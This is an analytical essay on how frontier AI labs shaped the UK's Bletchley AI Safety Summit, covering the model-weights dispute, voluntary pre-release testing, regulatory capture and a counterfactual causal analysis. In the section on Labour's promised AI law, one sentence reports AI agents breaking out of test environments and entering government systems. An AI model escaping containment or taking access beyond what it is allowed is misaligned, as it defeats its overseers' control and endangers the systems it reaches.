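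Altman had also suggested to the US Senate that the most capable models should require licences. The July paper on frontier AI, which reached Sunak's advisers, explored the same idea.

Hassabis and Amodei supported the British government in more general terms, praising international cooperation in their endorsements of the summit. According to *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* (Hughes, 2023), Hassabis appeared with Sunak at London Tech Week on 12 June and argued for the "precautionary principle" and for studying AI systems carefully as they became more powerful. Hughes described him as a government adviser on AI, so Hassabis was advising the state on a technology his company was selling.

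Amodei was more specific in November, when he said that governments needed to be able to measure and monitor AI models, in a statement for the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. Sunak had already decided to set up the AI Safety Institute by then, so Amodei was welcoming that decision rather than asking for it. Tech Monitor had observed in June that all the major labs were pushing for some regulation, but that it was unclear how much they wanted or who would bear the burden.

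### The watchdog that London never got

Downing Street took up the idea of an agency within days. According to PTI's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023), The Times reported on 3 June that Sunak was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the IAEA. A minister told the newspaper that Britain would be the best place for it because many leading companies already had a strong presence there. Plans were at an early stage, but the government might start recruiting quickly. Another press report, summarised in *Rishi to outline his vision for Britain to take the world lead*, said that Altman had promoted such a watchdog and had met Sunak the week before.

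The government was divided on this. Three days before the Times report, officials had told the Guardian that a new international organisation was unrealistic. An ally of Sunak told the Financial Times that the first task was to agree on a joint approach, according to Information Age's *Rishi Sunak lobbying for launch of UK-hosted global AI regulator*. Sajid Javid, a former chancellor who had advised the American company C3 AI, wanted both a regulator and a research body backed by Western governments.

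According to the Wilson Center, the watchdog was one of three proposals Sunak took to Washington, but the UK government's 7 June announcement promised only a summit and work towards an "international framework". Sunak did not give up the idea at once. On 8 June he told broadcasters that Britain was well placed to lead a "global architecture for regulation", according to LBC's *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks*. Four days later, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation.

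In the same speech he compared the summit to COP, the annual UN climate conference. In November, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that another climate body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, had inspired the expert report chaired by Bengio. The panel reviews research and has no power to inspect anyone, so Britain had moved from the nuclear model to a much weaker one.

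No public document explains why the summit did not create an international agency to inspect AI companies. Five months was long enough to organise a conference, but probably too short to negotiate a treaty and set up such an agency. The United States would also have had to let foreign inspectors into its leading companies, and Sunak may have learned in Washington that it would refuse.

About two weeks after OpenAI published its idea in a blog post, the prime minister's plans for a trip included that idea or one very like it. This is the best evidence that a lab influenced what Sunak wanted from the summit, although others were making the same comparison with the IAEA. Britain added the plan to put the agency in London. Both the agency and the London plan had been dropped by Bletchley, but the summit roughly delivered the voluntary steps by companies that OpenAI had suggested as a start, to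 be followed by action in individual countries.

### The dispute over model weights

The government's main request was access to the models. Sunak announced on 12 June that the three labs had promised "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. The wording was loose enough that a lab might have kept its promise by giving officials priority over other researchers for access to a model already on sale.

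TIME reported that officials had not settled the technical details, including whether they would get the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers and study how it works inside. With only a connection to the company's computers, British testers could not safely ask about nuclear secrets, and the company might be able to watch their work.

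The government asked the labs for their models' weights, and the labs refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and the labs had spent millions of dollars protecting them from hackers. They also feared that other governments, including undemocratic ones, would demand the same. According to TIME, officials soon realised that they could run the tests they had in mind through a chat interface. The officials dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake.

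It probably took longer than that. The two sides were still negotiating in the autumn, as the summit approached, according to Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit*, which summarised a Financial Times report. Anthropic's spokesperson said that sharing weights would have "significant security implications", and the company was considering offering access through an API, which lets outsiders send questions to a model. Someone close to the government's discussions said that the companies had reasonable concerns and that nobody yet knew how best to provide access.

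The labs' security argument was serious. A thief who copied the weights could use the model without the company's controls, and every extra copy would be another target. But the refusal also protected the labs' commercial secrets, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more to them.

The two sides eventually compromised. The labs agreed not to keep logs of the government's tests on their computers or make individual testers identify themselves. Some researchers had worried that a company that could see the tests might adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. The testers, for their part, would not type classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Safety Institute's chief scientist, told TIME that they could instead ask about a harmless virus, because a model that gives detailed advice on one could do the same for a dangerous one.

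Irving did not rule out asking for weights again. He thought some experiments could only be done inside the labs, at least with the access the institute had in early 2025. Officials had concluded that they needed the companies' goodwill more than the weights, because without it they might not be able to test anything.

### What the companies agreed at Bletchley

The testing statement of 2 November is very cautiously worded. In the UK government's text, the governments and ten companies "recognised the importance" of working together on tests. It says that developers have a responsibility to test their models and that governments "plan" to build up their own ability to do so. The statement does not oblige any company to hand over a model, and it contains no deadlines or penalties.

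In his closing speech, Sunak made the deal sound much firmer, calling it a "landmark agreement" to test new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that day that it was unclear whether the testing agreement was binding. Perrigo's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends with Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) reported that Sunak did not explain how the agreement differed from the June promise, or whether governments would get the models' weights or only API access. In the British press release, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, warned that voluntary commitments would mean little "without more accountability".

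The only binding requirement that week came from an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October. It made companies notify the US government when they trained potentially dangerous models and share safety test results before release. Biden could do this because most of the companies were American, whereas Sunak had to rely on persuasion.

The companies' record since then has been uneven. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported in early 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the institute any models before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful model available to the public, without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, told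 Politico that companies could not meet separate demands in every country, and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

Ian Hogarth replied that the companies had agreed to let governments test models before release and that the institute was "putting that into practice", according to China Daily. A government spokesperson said testing was already under way, which could have been true even if most of the tests came after release.

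Cooperation improved later in 2024. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, according to TIME, including at least three before their launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it often did not publish its results or say whether the companies had acted on them.

Google DeepMind, which had been the first to cooperate, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without publishing key safety information. Time magazine later confirmed that the institute had not received the model before its release. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers accused the company in August of breaking promises it had made at the 2024 summit.

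OpenAI and Anthropic, meanwhile, worked more closely with the testers. According to Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, both reported in October 2025 that they were working with the British and American institutes to strengthen their models' safeguards. But Hersey (2025) pointed out in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* that no rules required developers to share their models. So the companies still decided which models the institute saw and when.

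### Requests and results

| Request | Who made it | Result in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| An international agency to inspect the most powerful systems | OpenAI | Dropped after Sunak considered it |
| A yearly limit on progress, or a joint government project | OpenAI | Never adopted |
| Licences for the most capable models | Altman; explored by staff of OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft | Never adopted |
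| No licences or audits for less powerful models | OpenAI | Granted, since Britain did not license any models |
| International cooperation on safety | All three labs, in general terms | Granted, without binding duties |
| Testing before release | The government | Agreed voluntarily, then kept unevenly |
| Model weights | The government | Refused by the labs, then dropped |

The government imposed nothing in the table against the labs' wishes. Testing before release came closest to being imposed, because the companies had not publicly offered it, but they agreed to it and sometimes did not do it. The government gave way in the one clear conflict, which was over model weights.

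OpenAI did not get its most ambitious requests either, which is evidence against the idea that the labs dictated the outcome. But this did not hurt OpenAI commercially, since Britain did not adopt stricter rules in their place and the company could keep releasing products as before.

### Was it regulatory capture?

Critics accused the government of regulatory capture, meaning bending its policy in favour of the companies it was supposed to govern. Their complaints differed, and the evidence supports some better than others.

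Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute was mainly worried about who set the agenda. She told Politico in September 2023 that talking about "frontier" models was a way of suggesting that big technology companies had to be included in the discussion, because they were building those models. She wanted the Taskforce to listen more to civil society and to the communities AI affects. Jack Stilgoe, of the publicly funded research programme Responsible AI, also feared that "a narrow range of interests" might take over the Taskforce's agenda.

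Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, told Perrigo at Bletchley that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Vidushi Marda of the non-profit REAL ML said the most important decisions were opaque even to delegates like her who were in the room. The night before the summit, Michelle Donelan had told technology executives at a reception at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. Ministers were plainly trying to reassure the industry while asking it to accept scrutiny.

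This version of the charge has some support, since developers helped define frontier AI and officials consulted them about its dangers. But security officials had their own reasons to focus on weapons and cyberattacks, and the companies did not fully control the agenda. Kak herself welcomed a late change in the summit's scope to include nearer-term harms. A government spokesperson told Politico that ministers had consulted widely on the white paper and received a range of views, but that consultation was about regulation in general, not the summit.

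A related charge is that the big labs wanted rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. Kak warned that if the industry set the tone, governments would pass regulation that "further entrenches industry interests". Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reports that she praised the promises on testing but feared that a handful of companies would become even more dominant.

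Britain's record does not support this version. Sunak's advisers knew of the idea of licensing, but the government never introduced it. Quartz's *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* reported that, shortly before the summit, Sunak said Britain would not "rush to regulate" because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. A British start-up needed no more permission to train a model in 2024 than it had in 2022. The ten companies at the Bletchley testing session may have gained prestige from attending, but that hinders competitors much less than a licensing requirement would.

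Andrea Miotti of Conjecture made almost the opposite complaint. He called the labs' ties to effective altruists, who might otherwise have pressed them hardest, a "real regulatory capture story". On this view, the danger was that the companies would face too little regulation.

Later events fit Miotti's complaint better. The companies accepted no enforceable duties at Bletchley, and officials stopped seeking access to model weights partly to stay on good terms with them. Irving told TIME that it was "hard to avoid that kind of relationship" under a purely voluntary system. The institute also recruited from the labs. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is among the people OpenAI thanked at the end of its May 2023 proposal for an international agency.

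Leung told TIME that a body representing the public should make decisions about AI, and that only governments had the legitimacy to do so. A government that cannot test models has to rely on the companies' claims about what the models can do, and in 2023 most people who knew how to test them worked for AI companies. Hiring such people made the government less dependent on the labs' tests, even if it also brought the labs' ways of thinking into the institute.

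Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but within 15 months he was lobbying against a minor safety provision, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. This shift makes it harder to believe that OpenAI was disappointed when Britain did not adopt licences.

But a company captures policy only if it changes what the government would otherwise have done. British ministers decided in March 2023 against early legislation, before Sunak met the three chief executives together and before OpenAI proposed its agency. They ignored Altman's call for licences and kept to their plan. The lack of a British AI law in 2023 is therefore weak evidence that the labs prevented one.

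### Labour's promise of a law

The years since 2023 are a better test, because Labour promised before winning the 2024 election to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". No bill had reached Parliament by January 2025, when TIME noted that ministers had a reason not to antagonise companies that could expand or withdraw investment from Britain. In the following months the government renamed the AI Safety Institute and moved its focus towards security risks. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, attributed this shift to alignment with the new American priorities.

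*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026 the government was presenting itself as a world leader on AI regulation but could not agree on how far the rules should go. On 12 October the government announced defensive measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Around the same time it proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). If Parliament passed the clause, Britain could demand some of the access it had been requesting since 2023.

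In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found large gaps in the existing arrangements. They listed the lack of any statutory power to get access to models, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous activity. The committee was writing after AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. More than three years after Sunak announced "early or priority access", the state still depended on the companies' consent.

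In early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law. He told the BBC that it could cut the country off from the newest models and was not something any one country could pass (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could*). Officials had reasoned similarly in 2023, when they dropped their request for weights to avoid losing access to the models. A government that reasons this way may not regulate even if no company lobbies against a bill. The labs' power over British policy in 2026 came at least partly from having models that Britain wanted to use.

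## Would the Bletchley summit have happened without the developers?

Without ChatGPT and GPT-4, no prime minister would have called a summit on frontier AI in 2023. Because releasing a product is different from advocacy, it is more useful to ask what would have happened if the companies had released the same models but their leaders and staff had said nothing to make governments act.

"Without the developers" can mean three things. The smallest change would remove only the Downing Street meeting, and the three lab leaders would still have signed the extinction statement. A bigger change would remove their public warnings. Altman would not have called for licensing at the Senate, and the extinction statement would have had signatures from Hinton, Bengio and many other academics but no heads of labs. Removing all developer advocacy would also remove DeepMind's conversation with Sunak in April,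 any private briefings, and the signatures of the companies' employees. Hinton's warnings would remain, because he had left Google by May.

The answer also depends on which outcome is meant. It is easy to imagine some international meeting on AI without the developers, harder to imagine a leaders' summit in Britain in 2023, and harder still to imagine one centred on extreme risk. Even "leaders' summit" is a generous term. *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* (Cuéllar, 2023) lists the people at the closed final session, and the only visiting head of a national government it names is Giorgia Meloni of Italy.

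The companies also had to cooperate, since the summit would have achieved little without OpenAI and Google. Sunak said on Tools and Weapons that the companies were "very keen, because they thought it was necessary". But accepting an invitation does not necessarily mean they pushed for the summit.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists often use process tracing to explain a single event. They work out what evidence would exist if each possible explanation were true, then look for it.

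A hoop test is one that a true explanation must pass. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the day of the murder. If he was abroad, he is innocent, but being in town does not make him guilty. A smoking-gun test is one that only a true explanation is likely to pass. If the police find the suspect standing over the body with a smoking gun, he probably did it, but a suspect without a gun may still be guilty. Few real tests are this clear. Witnesses misremember and officials write documents with an audience in mind, so most evidence only shifts the odds a little.

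Passing a smoking-gun test does not exclude other explanations, according to a 2014 article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*. Proof that the meeting led to the summit would therefore not by itself prove that the summit depended on it.

The first test is the order of events. The meeting can have produced the summit only if Sunak had not settled on holding one before 24 May. TIME reported that Britain was already planning a summit when he met the chief executives. But TIME is the only source for this, and its chronology may be wrong, because the same passage describes Sunak asking about a declaration that nobody had yet published. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records Clifford telling MPs that Sunak decided to hold the summit "in the summer". That fits late May or June better than an earlier date, although Clifford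 was not trying to be exact. The meeting passes this test for now, but it would fail if a planning paper for the summit from early May came to light.

Sunak's remarks on 18 May, before the meeting, rule out the bolder claim that the meeting first made him want international action on AI. UKTN reported that he called for guardrails and talked about Britain "bringing people together". He later told Brad Smith that he had thought about AI since working in California, and that on taking office he wanted Britain to be well placed for it. The meeting may still have turned an existing ambition into a plan for a summit on the most serious risks. The 18 May remarks are consistent with this, since Sunak did not propose a new forum in them.

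The joint statement of 24 May gives some support to each side. It mentions "existential threats", as it would have to if the meeting were to explain a summit on extreme risk. But the UK Government also wrote that AI safety would increasingly be an international matter "as agreed at the G7", and that Britain would build on its existing work in other forums. So on the day of the meeting, officials credited the G7 summit in Hiroshima with the international part of the plan, though they may just have been polite to their allies.

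Sunak's testimony is the closest we have to conclusive evidence that the meeting led to the summit. He made the decision, and he says that this "particular moment" led to it. But he could plausibly have said so even if the summit had several causes, because a warning from three rivals makes a better story than a gradual change of mind. He was also advising Anthropic and Microsoft by the time he gave this account. His testimony is strong evidence that he now believes the meeting was decisive, and fairly good evidence that it mattered. An email from 25 May telling his staff to start work on a summit would be much stronger evidence.

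The announcement of 7 June is weaker evidence of what prompted the summit than it looks. The UK government included the meeting among its reasons, so the meeting remains a possible cause. The extinction statement came first in the list, but that doesn't show that the public warnings prompted the decision, because any press office would have put it there whatever the cause.

Sunak's comments in Washington that week show that his public reasons are poor evidence of the order of events. City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC* quotes him telling Sky News that "the creators themselves" had talked about risks on the scale of nuclear war and pandemics. He said people would rightly worry about that, and "that's why" he had been bringing the companies together to discuss guardrails. But he had met the three chief executives six days before the Center for AI Safety published its statement comparing AI risk with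 pandemics and nuclear war. Within a fortnight, he was presenting the statement as a reason for the meeting. TIME's sources may have made the same mistake 20 months later.

### AI diplomacy that owed the labs little

Other international work on AI from these years gives some idea of what governments would have done without the labs' warnings.

The best example is a summit on military AI in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023* (2022) shows that the Dutch had announced it by September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. They wanted to move military AI up the international agenda, according to the government's *About REAIM 2023*. South Korea co-hosted the summit, and the Dutch government counted 2,000 participants from 100 countries, including foreign ministers.

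The United States and China were among the more than 60 signatories of a "modest" call to action on military AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. It was not legally binding, and experts complained that it did not deal with AI-guided drones. Clifford later told MPs that the Bletchley Declaration was the first shared statement on frontier AI, and that the United States and China had signed it together "for the first time". That may be true of frontier AI, but both had signed the call to action on military AI nearly nine months earlier, and they needed no warning from OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic to do so.

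The Global Partnership on AI, which Britain joined when it began work in 2020, shows that governments were willing to cooperate on AI well before the extinction statement, but its main subject was the responsible use of AI, not extreme risk. It was also low-profile enough that Clifford, listing earlier international efforts for MPs, mentioned it only as part of the OECD's work.

The United Nations' advisory body on AI is a more ambiguous case. Secretary-General António Guterres published a plan for digital cooperation on 11 June 2020, according to the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. The plan's section on AI, as summarized in the United Nations' *Providing Global Steerage on Artificial Intelligence*, proposed an advisory body that would build countries' capacity and bring in those that global discussions had left out. The idea therefore did not come from the warnings of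 2023. But Guterres did not launch the body until October 2023, and the developers may have helped to speed it up. In June 2023 he had said that the alarm over generative AI was "loudest from the developers who designed it", and that the world had to take their warnings seriously, according to the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*.

The products are an alternative explanation for that timing. When Guterres launched the body, he began with the past year's advances in chatbots, voice cloning and image generators, and recalled watching a fake video of himself speaking perfect Chinese (United Nations' *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*).

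The Security Council's first formal meeting on AI, held on 18 July 2023, is very weak evidence that other institutions would have moved in the same direction without Britain. The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired it, and his government had announced it in the same press release as the summit. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing from an organisation that follows the council's work, described the session as part of a broader British campaign.

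The session also had a direct link to a lab, as Jack Clark of Anthropic was one of three people who briefed the members, according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). He argued that governments could not leave the development of AI to companies, and should learn to test the systems for themselves. Guterres, who spoke before him, said that AI's "creators themselves" had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. That concern also came from someone outside the companies. The third speaker, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for strategies to prevent superintelligence from causing human extinction, according to Glenn (2023), in *UN Security Council meeting on Artificial Intelligence on July 18, 2023*.

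The G7's Hiroshima process comes closest in rank to the Bletchley summit. On 30 October, two days before Sunak's summit opened, the G7 leaders welcomed a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI (G7, 2023). They wrote about protecting individuals, society, the rule of law and democratic values, and did not single out catastrophic risks.

| Case | Who took part | Main subject | Debt to the labs |
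|---|---|---|---|
| Hague summit, February 2023 | Foreign ministers, officials, experts | Military AI | None apparent |
| Global Partnership on AI, from 2020 | Governments and experts | Responsible use of AI | None apparent |
| UN advisory body, October 2023 | Experts advising the secretary-general | Cooperation and inclusion | Possibly its timing |
| Security Council, July 2023 | A foreign secretary and other governments' representatives | Peace and security | Anthropic briefed members, but Britain convened it |
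| G7 Hiroshima process, from May 2023 | Heads of government | Generative AI and democratic values | Unclear |

An international meeting on AI could happen without the developers' advocacy, as one already had in The Hague. But none of these efforts brought leaders together mainly to discuss extreme risk, which is some evidence that such a summit needed an extra push. The later cases weaken that evidence because, once Britain had announced its summit on 7 June, no other government had much reason to organise a rival event. They cannot show what other governments would have done without the British announcement.

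### How often would the meeting have been needed?

An example with invented figures clarifies the disagreement about the Downing Street meeting. In 100 versions of 2023 where the meeting takes place, a British leaders' summit follows in 90. If the meeting is cancelled in all 100 and only 30 still have a summit, then 60 of the 90 summits, or two thirds, depended on the meeting. If 70 still have a summit, only 20 of the 90 depended on it, or about a fifth.

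This is what Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the probability of necessity. It is the chance that an event would not have occurred without a supposed cause, given that both did in fact occur. Under two assumptions it has a simple formula:

(chance with the cause − chance without it) ÷ chance with the cause

The probability that the summit needed the meeting depends only on the ratio between the summit's chances with and without it. If the summit had a 60 per cent chance after the meeting and a 20 per cent chance without it, that probability would also be two thirds. For the probability to reach one half, a cause must at least double the chance of an event, and courts have often used that doubling as a test of legal responsibility.

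The first assumption is that the meeting never prevents a summit. It could have prevented one if, for instance, the three chief executives had offered Sunak such good voluntary promises that he saw no need for anything more. Some of the 30 summits that happen without the meeting would then not have happened with it, so more of the 90 would have depended on it, and the formula would give only a minimum.

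| Chance of a summit without the meeting | Share of summits that needed it | Highest possible share if the meeting could also prevent one |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 67% | 78% |
| 50% | 44% | 56% |
| 70% | 22% | 33% |

If a cause can sometimes prevent an outcome as well as produce it, it may have been necessary in more than half of the cases where both occurred, even though it did not double the outcome's probability. The middle row illustrates this point from *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025).

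The other assumption, that nothing else drives both the meeting and the summit, is doubtful. Sunak was already interested in AI, and Bloomberg Law took his remarks on 18 May as a sign that some leaders were growing nervous about it. A prime minister who is interested in AI and nervous about it is more likely both to invite the heads of the labs and to call a summit. Comparing him with a prime minister who never held the meeting would then exaggerate the meeting's effect, because the other might have had no interest in AI.

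Whether the meeting was necessary depends on how likely Sunak would have been to call a summit if the developers had not visited him that day. If that chance would still have been 60 per cent, the meeting was needed in only a third of cases. This is true even if less interested prime ministers would have called a summit 30 per cent of the time.

Tian and Pearl also define a probability of sufficiency, the chance that a cause would have produced an event in cases where neither occurred. In the 70 per cent case, 30 of the 100 versions without the meeting have no summit, and adding the meeting produces a summit in 20 of those 30. The meeting could therefore have been a strong push towards a summit that would probably have happened anyway. Sunak remembers feeling that push, but he may have noticed its strength without knowing what he would have done otherwise.

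Several documents could shift a reader's estimate between the 30 and 70 per cent figures. A note from before 24 May listing a summit among the options for following up the G7 would raise the estimated chance of a summit without the meeting. A dated letter from the Conservative MPs who wanted a summit would also raise it, especially with an encouraging reply. Evidence that officials were still planning to work only through the G7 on 24 May, and received new orders the next morning, would lower it. The Guardian's report of 31 May weakly supports the higher figure, because Sunak's officials described plans for international leadership to the paper without saying they came from the meeting, but the report did not mention a summit either.

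### The case that the summit depended on the labs

On 18 May Sunak wanted the G7 to coordinate its rules, and on 7 June he called his own summit. Three events in between could explain the change: the Hiroshima summit, the Downing Street meeting and the extinction statement. Hiroshima helps explain why he wanted an international approach, but not why he wanted a new forum. The lab leaders took part in the other two.

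Heads of government elsewhere had also seen ChatGPT, read about Hinton's resignation and, in some cases, gone to Hiroshima, but none of them called a summit on extreme risk. Clifford told ChinaTalk he had been surprised by "how much the UK was an outlier" in building up a government's own expertise in AI. An explanation that applies equally to France, Canada and Japan cannot explain why the UK acted differently. The Downing Street meeting can account for the difference because it was private, took place in London and, according to Sunak, who decided to hold the summit, changed his mind.

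Altman and Amodei had been to the White House on 4 May, and no American summit followed. Sunak may be the reason Britain held one. Clifford said Sunak believed that time was short, so he might have found another reason to hold a summit even without the developers.

### The case that it would have happened anyway

Philosophers call an event overdetermined when it has several causes, each of them enough without the others. If two people push open a door that either could open alone, neither is needed, because the door would still open with only one of them pushing.

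By the end of May, Sunak had other reasons to hold a summit. He wanted Britain to lead on AI, some of his MPs wanted an annual summit, and he was about to visit President Biden, who might support one. The Center for AI Safety would have published the extinction statement on 30 May with or without the meeting, and reporters would have asked him what he meant to do about it. He could plausibly have announced the same summit on the same day.

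People outside the labs could also have supplied much of the summit's content. Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, wrote that its staff had worked with the British government behind the scenes, arguing for an international panel of experts and for testing models before release, and helping to sketch out an AI institute. All three came out of the summit. Cuéllar had a reason to advertise his organisation's influence, and he mistakenly wrote that China had joined the commitment on testing. Still, Sunak evidently had sources of ideas other than the labs once he had decided to hold a summit.

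Several of the summit's other causes depended partly on the developers, which weakens the argument that those causes would have been enough on their own. The heads of all three labs signed the extinction statement. When politicians explained why they were worried, they repeatedly pointed out that the warnings came from the people building the technology. Biden talked about its "architects" and Guterres about its "creators". In September the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that AI's creators "don't know how it works", according to UN News' *World must pass ‘AI stress test’, UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*. These terms could also include Hinton and Bengio, and in June Guterres had called the people he meant "scientists and experts". But a warning from professors alone would have given politicians a weaker argument.

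The summit could probably have happened without the Downing Street meeting, largely because the same three men were about to give the same warning in public. If they had said nothing in private or in public, Sunak would have had fewer reasons to act and journalists fewer reasons to ask him about it.

### An answer, as far as the evidence goes

The table gives a judgement on whether each kind of advocacy was needed for each outcome. The verdicts get stronger from left to right because more specific events are easier to prevent. The last row has the strongest verdicts because it removes the most advocacy.

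| What is taken away | Some international meeting on AI | A leaders' summit in Britain in 2023 | A British leaders' summit centred on extreme risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Downing Street meeting | Not needed | About even | About even, leaning towards needed |
| The lab leaders' public warnings | Not needed | Probably not needed | About even |
| All developer advocacy | Not needed | Probably needed | Very probably needed |

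There seems to have been about a 50 per cent chance of a British summit if the three men had never come, which is close to the middle row of the worked example. Sunak's testimony is too direct for the figure to be much higher, but his remarks of 18 May, the pressure from his MPs and the statement due on 30 May make a much lower one hard to justify.

The public warnings rank below the meeting as a cause of the British summit because of the dates. If Sunak gave his instructions on 25 May, the extinction statement came too late to prompt them. Altman's Senate testimony and OpenAI's 22 May proposal for an international agency came early enough, but the government cited neither when it announced the summit. If Sunak instead decided in June, the warnings should rank above the meeting.

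The developers influenced the summit's subject more than the decision to hold one. Two weeks before it opened, Sunak was still pushing other countries to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*), so the emphasis came from the hosts rather than their guests. Even if the companies had said nothing, Sunak could have taken it from Hinton, Hogarth's essay or his own security officials. But the government had heard from campaigners and academics for years without doing much about extreme risk, and it made the subject the centre of its diplomacy only after the people building the systems had said they were worried too.

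## Would one summit have become a series without them?

British officials were planning a series before the first summit opened. On 19 October 2023, two weeks beforehand, Milligan and Deutsch reported that Britain wanted follow-up meetings every six months to check on progress. Some Conservative MPs had already wanted an annual summit that spring. OpenAI had asked for a permanent agency rather than a recurring conference.

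In his closing speech at Bletchley, Sunak said that keeping AI safe was "not the work of a single summit" and announced that the participants wanted Bletchley to be "the first of a series of international safety summits". According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), South Korea had agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would host the next in-person summit a year later.

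The participants also left work for the later summits. In its summary of the meeting, the UK government expected the South Korean and French summits to return to the more ambitious proposals that delegates had put off. Bengio's expert report also needed an audience, and its first two editions came out shortly before the summits in Paris and New Delhi.

| Summit | Date | Title | Time since the last one |
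|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Between six and seven months |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Nearly nine months |
| New Delhi | 16–21 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | A year |
| Geneva | 2027 | AI Summit | Not yet held |

The British timetable roughly held for one summit. After that the hosts chose their own dates, and they also changed the subject.

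### The hosts' reasons

South Korea gave a diplomatic reason for taking part, with its spokesperson calling the country "a world leader in technologies like AI" that recognised the importance of working with others. It was already interested in AI diplomacy before Bletchley, having co-hosted the Hague summit on military AI. But it designed the Seoul summit, which Britain co-hosted, as a sequel to Bletchley. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* said the purpose was to monitor progress on the principles in the Bletchley Declaration and prepare for the French summit. The South Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, also had his own aim, an international AI organisation under the United Nations, which he called for on the first day at Bletchley. In Seoul, the leaders' declaration put innovation and inclusion alongside safety.

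France changed the summit's focus after agreeing to host it. In November 2023, a spokesperson for the French presidency welcomed a "work cycle" on the risks of frontier models and said France would be happy to host the next meeting. By February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, and the "action" in the new title meant adopting AI. He also used the summit to announce that private investors had pledged nearly €110 billion for AI in France. AI companies had plenty to gain from such a summit, but Amodei called it a "missed opportunity", so the head of at least one of the three labs did not get the summit he wanted.

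India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, co-chaired the Paris summit, where he argued that everyone should have access to AI, "especially in the Global South" (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). The French presidency then announced that India would host the next summit. New Delhi was the first summit in the series to take place in one of those countries. The Indian government organised it around "People, Planet, and Progress" and put on an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors, where Indian companies could show their models to the world. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all came, and Microsoft announced that it was on course to invest $50 billion in bringing AI to lower-income countries by the end of the decade. The companies clearly found the summits useful by then, but their attendance is not evidence that they pressed India to hold one.

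Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced that his country would host the 2027 summit in Geneva. Switzerland's motives are the hardest to judge, since the event has yet to happen. Geneva regularly hosts diplomats and is home to the UN's European headquarters and many of its agencies. The summit's title does not yet include a theme. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, so governments now seem to want to hold these summits without much persuasion from Britain.

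The South Korean and French statements from Bletchley do not mention any request from a company. This is weak evidence that no company made one, because a government would be unlikely to publicize it. Companies had a commercial reason to want countries to coordinate. On Tools and Weapons, Brad Smith of Microsoft told Sunak that without coordination AI companies would have to go "from capital to capital" repeating the same process, and might end up selling different products in each country. He preferred the system used in aviation, in which one country tests a new aircraft and the others accept the result. But he also laughed as he called the series an "almost traveling circus of AI summits", which may suggest that he had not lobbied for it.

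### Did the later summits need Bletchley?

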